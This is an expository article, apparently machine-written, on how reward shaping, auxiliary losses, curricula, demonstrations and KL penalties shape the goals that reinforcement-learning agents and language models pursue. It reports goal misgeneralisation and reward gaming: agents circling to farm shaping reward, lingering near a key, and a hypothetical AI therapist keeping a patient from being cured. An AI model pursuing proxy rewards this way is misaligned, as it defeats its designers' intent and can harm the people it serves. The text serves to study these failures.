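# Curricula, Auxiliary Objectives and Demonstrations as Part of an Agent's Goal Specification

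## What an agent learns from besides its reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. Designers write a reward function, which assigns a number to each action, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase the total. They usually treat this function, which we call the nominal reward, as the statement of what the agent should pursue.

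The same designers also decide which tasks the agent practises and in what order, how long each attempt lasts, whether the agent first copies examples, and which extra rewards or penalties to add to help it learn. These choices make up the training recipe. Designers often make them for speed, stability or convenience, but some also affect what the agent pursues in situations that training never covered.

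### The basic terms, in one small maze

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses a small maze that illustrates all the vocabulary. The maze is an 8 by 8 grid of cells, some of them walls, with the agent in one cell and an object, such as a red cross, in another. The state is the current arrangement of walls, agent and object, which the agent sees as a picture. The actions are up, down, left and right. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which gives each action a probability in each state. An episode is one attempt at one maze, and it ends when the agent reaches the object or after 200 steps. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step.

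The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards counting for less. A number between 0 and 1, the discount $\gamma$, sets how much less:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

Brown and Young set $\gamma$ to 0.95. An agent that reaches the cross on its fourth move then has a return of −0.1 − 0.095 − 0.090 + 0.857, or about 0.57. The return is about −0.11 if it takes ten moves and about −2 if it never arrives. Training runs many episodes, each in a new maze, and makes actions that led to higher returns more probable.

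*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same terms to a language model. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an episode is one complete response. The policy is the model. The reward usually comes only at the end, for instance 1 if the final answer is correct. Designers commonly set the discount to 1 because every response has a finite length.

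Language models go through reinforcement learning only after two earlier stages. Pre-training teaches the model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to reproduce example responses. Given a prompt $x$ and an example response $y$, training raises $\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, the total log-probability of the response's tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and receives a score for them. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning two variants of one model, then running reinforcement learning separately on each, with a program checking the answers. The variant that reasons at length got a harder mix of tasks.

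### What goes into the training recipe

The recipe has seven main parts.

- A shaping term is extra reward on top of the nominal reward. In the maze, a designer might add a small bonus for every step that brings the agent closer to the cross.
- An auxiliary loss is a second training objective alongside the main one. The recipe in *GRADUS* (2026), which trains language-model agents, includes a penalty with weight 0.01 on how far the model's output probabilities drift from those of an earlier model.
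- Demonstrations are examples of behaviour that the agent learns to imitate. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, had a small language model learn from 1,500 written answers before any reinforcement learning began.
- Training instructions are text that accompanies the tasks. In the same experiment every question opened with a label, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". That is about as little text as a designer could add, and it turned out to matter a great deal.
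- The curriculum is the choice, mix and order of tasks. The model in *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) learned to answer questions about long documents in three rounds of reinforcement learning, with limits of roughly 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Only the permitted length changed between rounds.
- Episode length is the point at which an attempt stops: 200 steps in the maze, about 32,000 tokens in *GRADUS*.
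- The discount is 0.95 in the maze and commonly 1 for language models.

### Changing the best policy, or breaking a tie

Most of these parts have a place in the quantity that training tries to raise, the full training objective. In simplified form it is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \,(R_{t+1} + F_{t+1})\right] - \beta L(\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $R$ the nominal reward, $F$ the shaping term, $T$ the maximum episode length, and $L$ an auxiliary loss with weight $\beta$. The average runs over the training tasks, together with any instructions attached to them. A change to any of these can change which policy has the highest $J$. Suppose the designer of the maze pays 0.5 for every step closer to the cross and charges nothing extra for steps away. From four steps out, walking straight to the cross now earns about 2.4, while shuffling back and forth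 for the whole episode earns about 3.1. The designer still wants the agent at the cross, but going there promptly is no longer the best policy.

Demonstrations that precede reinforcement learning and the order in which tasks arrive do not appear in the formula, but both can affect which policy the agent learns. Training can stop short of the best score, in which case the result depends on where training started and the path it took. More important for what follows, many policies usually tie for the best score, and something other than the score has to determine which of them the agent ends up with.

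Ties exist because training covers only some situations. Take an agent that has only ever trained on red crosses, and put it in a maze with a red ring and a blue cross. Here are three rules it might have learned:

- go to crosses
- go to red things
- go to things that are both red and a cross, and otherwise wander

The three rules produce the same moves and the same return in every training maze. In the new maze, the first rule leads the agent to the blue cross, the second to the red ring, and the third to neither. No training episode contained this pair of objects, so the rules could not be distinguished by their returns. Brown and Young describe behaviour on new pairs as "unconstrained by the training objective".

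The agents did not behave at random in such mazes, though. One trained on red crosses alone strongly favoured crosses over red things. Another, trained first on a different red object and then on red crosses, favoured red more and crosses much less. Both finished training on the same task with the same reward. Each training recipe was run only once, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the similar pattern across the 108 agents in that part of the study.

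In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. They retrained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only details such as the random seed, the number that starts off a program's random choices. The retrained models scored about the same on familiar data but differed more on tests designed to stress them. Choices that engineers make for convenience, such as how to set a network's initial weights, can therefore determine how a model behaves in use.

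Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately created an example by fine-tuning a language model on answers from two invented characters. Alice answers correctly when a question carries label A and refuses when it carries label B, and Bob does the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model responded as each character about half the time. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on A-labelled questions only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on the same set of questions rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B.

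A model that answered correctly under both labels would have earned just as much reward in that training, but the demonstrations contained no such character, and training settled on Alice. The same work includes a small proof for an idealised model, a weighted mixture of fixed policies in which training adjusts only the weights. Policies that earn less than the best reward fade out. Among policies that tie for best, one with a larger starting weight keeps gaining weight relative to the others. The starting weights therefore decide between tied policies, and in the experiment those weights came from the demonstrations. The construction is artificial and shows that this outcome is possible, but not how often it happens.

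### Goals and goal misgeneralisation

An agent's goal here means what its choices consistently favour, including in situations unlike its training. This definition does not depend on whether the agent has inner experience. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) likewise treats a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view the model as performing that task well, whether or not the model represents the goal internally. Under this definition, several goals can fit an agent's behaviour in training, and fewer of them will fit once the situation changes.

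Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent that behaved well in training competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. This competence separates it from ordinary failure. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations and tried to make the distinction exact. They compare two explanations of an agent's path: that it came from something optimising one of many possible rewards, or from one of many unoptimised policies. A failure counts as goal misgeneralisation if the agent earns little reward in the new setting and its path is more probable under the optimising explanation. They could compute this for a small grid but not for large environments. Shah and colleagues added the condition that the agent must also be capable of the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning.

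The best-known example is CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the far right. When they moved it to random places, the agent ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. The reward function was correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward during training. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem without changing the reward function.

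In a second test, an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze was offered a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. A follow-up suggests that such choices can depend on the random seed used in training, not just on a general preference for colour over shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze, changing only the seed between runs of the same experiment. Given a green line and a yellow gem, many agents went for the line and others for the gem, and most kept their skill at navigating. The paper's proposed explanation is that yellow reaches the agent as a signal in both the red and green colour channels, so an agent that happened to find the line through the green channel would later pick green things. Nobody chose that preference, and the training scores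 would not have revealed it.

Shah and colleagues described cases in which the deciding factor was a part of the training setup that designers do choose. In one, it was episode length. An agent earns reward by gathering apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields, which earn nothing but destroy a monster on contact. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around. In 200-step episodes, where the monsters were often all gone after a while, these agents kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes with the same reward did not have this problem.

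In their other main case, an agent must visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, gaining 1 for a correct visit and losing 1 for a wrong one. The Cultural General Intelligence Team (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, trained the agent alongside an expert bot that knew the order and sometimes vanished. An auxiliary loss trained the agent to predict the bot's position, and an automatic curriculum adjusted the difficulty. The reward function had no term for following the bot. Without the bot, or without the auxiliary loss, the agent failed to solve even part of the task.

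The curriculum changed how the agent used the bot. In a small, fixed world, the agent first learned to follow the bot, then to remember the route, and finally to work out the order for itself. When the curriculum steadily enlarged the world, the agent kept relying on the bot. Trial and error takes longer in a larger world, so here the curriculum may have changed which policy was best, rather than selecting between equally good policies.

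In training the bot was always right, so following it and visiting the spheres in the correct order called for much the same behaviour. Shah and colleagues later replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and scored far worse than random movement would have, even though it could observe its own past reward. By contrast, when they flipped the agent's view upside down, it merely got stuck, which is a failure of capability.

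Such a diagnosis is harder to confirm in a language model. Shah and colleagues point to InstructGPT, an early assistant, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps it had trained mostly on harmless questions, where "be informative" and "be informative unless it does harm" earn the same reward. But the people who rated its answers in training had instructions to put helpfulness first, so the reward itself may have favoured the advice, in which case the model did not misgeneralise. Shah and colleagues leave the case open. They also note that they designed many of their examples to show misgeneralisation, so the collection is weak evidence of how common it is.

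Later theory points to the same cause. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls training ambiguous when two substantially different objectives fit it equally well, and proves that such training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in other situations. The result does not establish which objective the agent will pursue, but the experiments above suggest that the training recipe often influences this.

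An agent's goal specification is the set of choices and documents that determine, or are meant to determine, what it pursues. If shaping terms, demonstrations, task order and other such influences help determine which goal an agent shows where its reward left this open, are they part of that specification? If they are, what would reviewing and auditing them involve?

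## When an added shaping reward changes the best policy

Of the seven parts of the training recipe, the shaping term is closest to the nominal reward. The agent receives their sum as one number per step and cannot separate the task reward from the shaping reward using that number alone. Shaping also has the most developed theory of the seven parts.

Designers add shaping terms because many nominal rewards are sparse. An agent rewarded only at a distant goal may wander for a very long time with almost nothing to learn from. The obvious remedy is to reward progress towards the goal. The maze bonus of 0.5 for each step towards the cross did this, but it also made moving back and forth worth more than reaching the cross.

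*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes two real experiments in which this happened. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to steer a bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for getting closer. It learned to circle the goal, collecting reward on each approach and never finishing. In a boat race that Amodei and Clark described in 2016, the agent earned reward for hitting targets along the course, so it drove in circles through the same targets and never completed a lap.

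### Paying for differences in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which would usually be higher for states that look more promising. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

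where $\gamma$ is the same discount that the agent's return uses. Roughly speaking, the agent gains by moving to a higher potential and pays when it moves back down. The theorem is that adding $F$ to the nominal reward leaves the set of best policies exactly as it was, whatever numbers the designer chose for $\Phi$.

The proof is short. Write out the discounted sum of the shaping rewards along any path:

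$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) + \dots$$

The term $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does every later potential until the last. After $T$ steps, all that remains is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

In a task that never ends, the first term on the right shrinks to zero if the potentials are bounded. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the agent's starting state. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

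A loop between two states shows how the shaping rewards cancel. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, $\Phi(A) = 0$ and $\Phi(B) = 1$. Moving from A to B earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Moving back earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.9 because it comes one step later. The agent still gets an immediate reward for moving to B, but the loop's discounted rewards sum to zero, so repeating it gains nothing.

If the designer simply adds a reward of 0.9 for each move from A to B, with no penalty for moving back, each lap earns 0.9 and circling forever returns 0.9 / (1 − 0.81), or about 4.7. If a goal worth 1 lies one step beyond B and ends the episode, going straight there returns only 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, so the agent does better by circling. With the potential-based bonus and a potential of zero at the goal, going straight there returns 0.9, the same as with no shaping.

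The maze bonus can be repaired in the same way, by setting the potential of each cell to −0.5 times its distance from the cross. From four steps out, walking straight to the cross then returns about 2.57, up from 0.57 without shaping, and shuffling until time runs out returns about 0, up from −2. Both returns rise by 2, the negative of the starting cell's potential.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy score highest. Bahrpeyma (2026) stresses in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this means no other form is safe under all possible rules for how actions change the state. A particular bonus or penalty of another form can still be harmless. For example, a penalty of 5 for walking into a wall of the maze is not derived from a potential, but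 the shortest route stays best because it never touches a wall. In a different maze, where pushing on a wall opens a shortcut, the same penalty could change the best policy.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to the reward preserve the best policies of one given environment. A new reward $R'$ qualifies if there is some function $\Psi$ of the state for which

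$$\mathbb{E}\left[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\Psi(s')\right] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality for exactly the actions that were best before. This set is wider than potential-based shaping. But changes that pass the test in one environment may fail in another, whereas potential-based shaping passes in all of them.

### Treating means as ends

A plain progress bonus rewards the agent for being in a useful state. Marklund and colleagues asked how much damage a small bonus of this kind can do. They distinguish terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people want because they lead to something else. A reward function should express terminal goals, but designers often mix in some instrumental ones.

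To make "mix in" exact, they use the value of a state, $V_*(s)$, which measures how much reward lies ahead of it, relative to the long-run average, if the agent acts as well as possible. A stepping stone can have low reward and high value. A proxy reward $\hat r$ conflates the true reward $r$ with value if

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some positive $c$, some constant $k$ and some $\beta$ above 0 and at most 1. Rescaling or shifting a reward does not affect which policy is better, so $c$ and $k$ are there only to allow for that. The number $\beta$ is the degree of conflation, that is, the share of value in the blend.

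The example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where it receives a reward of 0. Each attempt to move from there has a small probability $\epsilon$ of taking it to the instrumental state, where it receives a reward of −1. Moving from the instrumental state always leads to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward $M$ and sends the agent back to the common state. The agent can also stay in the instrumental state indefinitely. Policies are ranked by their average reward per step, without discounting.

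With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/50$, the agent waits about 50 steps in the common state on each round. Under the intended policy, which always moves, a round lasts about 52 steps and earns −1 + 20 = 19, or about 0.37 per step. Solving the paper's equations with these numbers gives the values below, measured from the common state.

| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
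| Instrumental | −1 | 18.3 | 1 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 19.6 | 20 |

The proxy differs from the true reward only at the instrumental state, where it gives 1, compared with 20 at the goal. Under the proxy, the intended round earns 21 in 52 steps, or about 0.40 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 1 per step. The best policy for the proxy therefore goes to the instrumental state and stays there. Staying there earns −1 per step under the true reward, the lowest average any policy can get.

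The proxy in the table corresponds to a blend with about 10% value in it, and with these numbers about 7% would be enough to cause this failure. The general theorem shows that for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however slight, every policy that is best for the proxy earns −1 per step if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough. The proof's thresholds are higher than necessary, since at 10% conflation it requires $M$ above 900, while the example already fails at $M = 20$.

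The 1999 theorem shows that the mistake was to reward the agent for being in a valuable state instead of for changes in value. If the designer had used the same value function as a potential, staying put would have earned nothing extra. It would still have averaged −1 per step, compared with 0.37 for the intended round.

In many systems, the conflated reward is learned rather than written by hand. Developers commonly show people pairs of short clips of behaviour, ask which they prefer, and fit a reward function to the answers. People tend to judge a clip partly by where it seems to be heading, but the fitting procedure assumes they judge only what happens within it. It can therefore assign high reward to a state that is only promising. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way between single steps, and the data are unlimited, the learned reward equals the value function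 up to a constant. In the three-state example, optimising that reward leads to the worst outcome when $\epsilon$ is 1/50 and $M$ is above about 1.02. With longer clips, the learned reward mixes reward and value.

Some evidence of this comes from outside the toy example. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with reward functions learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder to get a key, which completes the level and ends the game. The learned reward function also gave reward for being near the key, and agents stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is prone to this when high-reward states are hard to revisit and the agent can linger in states with high value but poor reward. They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist. Curing the patient ends the sessions, so an agent rewarded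 for small steps towards a cure might keep the patient taking small steps.

These cases fit the pattern only loosely. The paper says that its definition is probably too strict for real learned rewards, and the theorem covers only the three-state example. The theorem shows that a small amount of conflation can be enough, but it doesn't estimate how often real rewards contain that much. It does show that rewarding useful steps can have worse effects than making an agent work the way a person would.

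### Endings, time limits and changing bonuses

In an episode that ends, the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains unless the designer removes it. For example, the designer might add a second exit from state B in the earlier two-state loop, leading to a dead end that gives no reward, and assign that dead end a potential of 2. Leaving B for the goal then gives a total reward of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, while leaving for the dead end gives 0 + 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, so the agent prefers the dead end.

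The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero in every state that ends an episode. Skalse and colleagues include this condition in their definition of potential-based shaping. If a neural network learns the potential during training, the designer has to impose the condition, because learning does not guarantee it.

Time limits leave a similar remainder. In the maze, with a discount of 0.95, the factor $\gamma^T$ is about 0.00004 for a limit of 200 steps, which is too small to matter much, but it would be 0.28 for a limit of 25 steps. With a discount of 1, which is common for language models, the factor stays at 1, and the agent can gain by being in a state with high potential when time runs out.

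Designers often want to fade the shaping out as the agent improves. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the potential may change during training, provided each step subtracts the potential in force when the agent leaves a state and adds the one in force when it arrives. Reducing the weight on the whole bonus breaks this rule. Suppose the weight halves while the agent is in state B of the loop. The agent gained 0.9 on the way out but loses only 0.45 on the way back, so the lap yields a net bonus of 0.45. Bahrpeyma notes that putting the weight inside the potential fixes this, because the agent then loses exactly what it gained.

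### The same best policy, a different learned one

The theorem concerns the best policy, which training may not reach. Potential-based shaping also preserves any ties for best, so the three rules that fitted the red-cross training would still earn equal returns. But shaping could change which rule the agent learned, because it affects how learning proceeds.

Potential-based shaping is easiest to understand in Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns for every action in every state. As Bahrpeyma explains, Wiewiora proved in 2003 that a Q-learner with this shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped one whose table starts at the potential $\Phi(s)$ instead of zero. The two behave identically under the usual ways of choosing actions. The potential therefore works as a first guess at how good each state is.

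Policy-gradient methods, which include most of those used for language models, instead adjust the probability of each action directly, according to the return that followed it. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proves that potential-based shaping leaves the average update unchanged. The reason is similar to the telescoping argument. Shaping subtracts the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, from the return after every action taken in $s$, so it favours none of them. But shaping can make individual updates noisier, so learning may get slower or stop at a worse policy.

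Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that adding the same constant to every potential measurably improved the results of shaping with neural networks, although the constant makes no difference in the idealised theory.

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to run at commanded speeds under three set-ups, ten times each. The first used only a baseline reward, mostly for matching the commanded speed and turning rate. The second added direct bonuses for an upright body, a body height of 0.60 metres and symmetrical legs. The third used the same quantities as potentials.

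All three set-ups learned to run about equally well, and the potential-based version learned only slightly faster. The variance in its final scores between runs was 0.95, about half that with direct bonuses (1.9) or with none (2.0). The direct bonuses affected behaviour more than the potentials did. The robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres with the bonuses, close to the target, and at 0.639 metres with the potentials.

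Jeon and colleagues then varied the weight of each bonus from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Performance was much less sensitive to the weight when the bonuses were potential-based. When direct bonuses were weighted heavily, the robot did worse on the baseline reward in order to earn the bonus. This effect was strongest with the bonus for staying upright, since runners naturally lean and sway. The researchers therefore recommend the potential-based form, but note that most successful robotics work has used direct bonuses.

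Robots trained on the baseline reward alone tended to run with their legs turned inwards, probably because that helped them stay upright early in training. Both kinds of shaping corrected this. In theory, potential-based shaping should not have changed which gait was best, but it did change the gait that training found.

The set-up was not a pure case, however. Training was unstable with the proper formula, so the researchers set the discount inside the shaping term to 1 while the agent's return kept a discount of 0.99. The result equals a true potential-based term plus a direct bonus at a hundredth of its weight:

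$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

In the two-state loop, the same shortcut would earn the agent 0.1 per lap. For the humanoid, the leftover reward was small, and the paper acknowledges giving up strict invariance. The study measured running performance, so it does not show whether shaping also affects which goal an agent pursues in new situations.

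### Curiosity bonuses

A curiosity bonus is a shaping term that rewards the agent for reaching states that are new to it or that it predicts badly, without any assumption about which states are closer to the goal. Designers add it in the hope that the agent will come across the nominal reward while exploring. The bonus normally fades as the agent gets to know its surroundings.

A bonus for poor prediction doesn't run out when something stays unpredictable. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Intrinsic Motivation (Student Abstract)* (Forbes and Roberts, 2024) cites an experiment by Burda and colleagues in which an agent with this bonus could get stuck watching a screen of flashing images, because there was always another image it had failed to predict.

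The repair that Forbes and Roberts propose lets the agent keep its bonuses during the episode and charges them back at the end. If the bonus at step $n$ was $F_n$, the final step $N$ carries the charge

$$-\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \gamma^{\,n-N} F_n$$

Discounting this penalty back to the start multiplies it by $\gamma^N$, so it exactly cancels the discounted sum of the bonuses. An agent that watched the screen all day would end with no more net bonus than one that never looked. The proof assumes that the bonus at any step does not depend on later actions, which holds for most curiosity bonuses.

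They tested this in DoorKey, a small grid world, with a bonus that shrank each time the agent revisited a state in the same episode. With a medium-sized bonus, the agent needed 42% less training with the repaired version than with the plain one, and it finished the task in 52 steps on average instead of 61. With the largest bonus, it needed about a fifth as much training with the repaired version as with the plain one. With the smallest bonus, in an easier setting, the agent converged slightly sooner with the plain version, but to a slightly slower policy. Without any bonus, the agent learned the task only in that easier setting.

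Those results come from a version that also subtracts the average bonus from each bonus. Without this adjustment, the repair failed to learn in both harder settings, averaging about 635 steps per episode, although the theorem covers both versions. The penalty at the end of each episode may have contributed to this failure. With a discount of 0.995, a bonus of 1 at the start of a 635-step episode leads to a penalty of about 24 at the end.

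Later repairs are designed to avoid a single large correction. Bahrpeyma describes one that spreads the correction over the episode, and another that uses the agent's own estimates of future reward to apply a correction only where the bonus would make a worse action look best. The second method outperformed earlier repairs in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where episodes are long and rewards are rare. Its guarantee depends on the agent reaching a stable policy.

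### Letting measured results set the bonus

Designers often want to reward an action, such as braking near a junction, rather than a state, such as being near the junction. The 1999 theorem does not cover this. If the potential also depends on the action, the sum of the shaping rewards still telescopes, but it leaves $-\Phi(s_0, a_0)$, which differs between first actions. This effectively penalizes the agent for choosing an action the designer rated highly.

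Gupta and colleagues tested what happens when designers use the potential-based formula this way regardless. In one task, CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and a good policy scores about 500. They tried a helpful bonus that rewarded actions matching a good policy and a misleading bonus that rewarded actions matching a bad one.

| How the bonus entered | Helpful bonus | Misleading bonus |
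|---|---|---|
| Simply added to the reward | 499 | 9 |
| Potential-based formula, applied to actions | 9 | 500 |
| Weighted automatically | 487 | 476 |

With the formula, good advice badly hurt the agent's performance and bad advice improved it, as the reversed sign of the fee would suggest. In MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the agent using the formula scored zero with both bonuses tested. These results show the risk of using the formula outside its conditions, but they do not contradict the theorem for state-based potentials.

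The third row is their own method, which has two levels. The inner level trains the agent on a blend of the nominal reward, the designer's bonus and a learned term. The outer level adjusts the blend so that the resulting agent scores well on the nominal reward alone. It also favours blends that work with a low discount factor, because the agent then learns sooner whether an action was good. In a grid world, the nominal reward was 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer's misguided bonus was 50 for each entry to the central cell. The method learned to penalise entering that cell.

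This takes more computation than ordinary training because the outer level has to estimate how changing the blend would change the trained agent. The outer level also judges bonuses only by the nominal score, so it can detect a bonus that lowers that score but cannot distinguish between two bonuses that lead to equally good scores and different goals.

### How strong the guarantees are now

Bahrpeyma sorts current methods by the strongest property established for each. The counts below cover 21 methods that add a bonus to the nominal reward and revise that bonus during training. One method appears twice because it has different guarantees in different settings.

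| Grade | What supports the method | Count |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | A proof that the best policies stay exactly the same | 6 |
| G2 | A proof that the agent reaches the original solution in the limit | 1 |
| G3 | A weaker proof, such as approximate or special-case results | 4 |
| G4 | No such proof, but the method adjusts the bonus by measured performance | 5 |
| G5 | Mainly experiments | 6 |

Ordinary curiosity bonuses are in the lowest grade, and the two-level method of Gupta and colleagues is in G4. None of the six methods that tune their bonus by measured performance has a G1 proof, although the theory does not rule one out. Bahrpeyma suggests that letting a system learn the potential instead of the bonus itself is a promising route, because whatever it learns then stays within the safe form. The sample is hand-picked, so the counts describe only these methods.

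Even the top grade covers only the mathematical form of the bonus, not whether a neural network trained on stored experience meets the theorem's conditions. In one common failure, a program recomputes half of an old shaping reward with a newer potential and leaves the other half unchanged, so the terms no longer cancel. The proofs can also be wrong. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues published a way to turn any advice into a potential and claimed that it preserved the best policy. Five years later Behboudian and colleagues showed that it could change the best policy, and that correcting the error removed much of the method's benefit.

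## Auxiliary losses, penalties and style rewards

Potential-based shaping adds reward in a way that is guaranteed not to change the best policy. Most of the extra terms in language-model training lack this guarantee. Designers add them to get a different policy, for example one that stays close to an earlier model or reaches the answer in fewer words. These terms also have side effects, some of them on tasks that weren't part of the training.

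### The penalty for drifting from a reference model

Reinforcement learning on a language model usually starts from a model that already writes well. If training maximises reward alone, the best policy puts all its probability on whichever response scores highest. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward function, because the objective doesn't reward keeping a range of answers. In practice, the text becomes less fluent and more repetitive.

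The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss on how far the model has moved from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $y$ runs over the possible responses to a prompt. The divergence is zero if the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. With reward $r(y)$ and penalty weight $\beta$, training maximises

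$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The best policy for this objective has an exact formula. Writing $r(y)$ as $\beta \ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$ brings both terms under one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Dividing it by its sum, $Z$, gives one:

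$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then takes the form given in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026):

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

Korbak and colleagues read this formula as Bayes's rule, which updates a prior belief in the light of evidence. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the updated distribution. On this reading, training revises an existing range of responses instead of searching for the single best one. They argue that the penalty explains why the training works more than reward maximisation does, because maximising reward without the penalty leads to collapse, while some methods that match a target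 distribution without reinforcement learning do well. They concede that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on choosing settings such as $\beta$.

The formula is easiest to use as a ratio between two responses, $a$ and $b$, because $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model admits uncertainty in 10% of its answers to some question, and doing so raises the reward by 1. The odds of admitting uncertainty start at 1 to 9. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy multiplies those odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so it admits uncertainty about 45% of the time and still gives the lower-reward answer more than half the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000, and the best policy admits uncertainty more than 99.9% of the time.

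The scale of the reward matters too. Doubling every reward does not change which policy gets the most reward, but under a KL penalty it is equivalent to halving $\beta$, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

### What the reference model settles

When two responses earn the same reward, the exponential factor is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference model. Say a maths problem has an algebraic solution and a geometric one, and the reference model writes the algebraic one nine times as often. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the best policy keeps that nine-to-one ratio.

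GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, stress that lowering the weight $\beta$ does not make a rare solution more likely relative to a common one that earns the same reward. They instead change the reward, adding a bonus for good responses that the reference model rarely produces. In the example, a bonus of $\beta \ln 9$ for the geometric solution, or 0.22 at $\beta = 0.1$, would make the two solutions equally likely.

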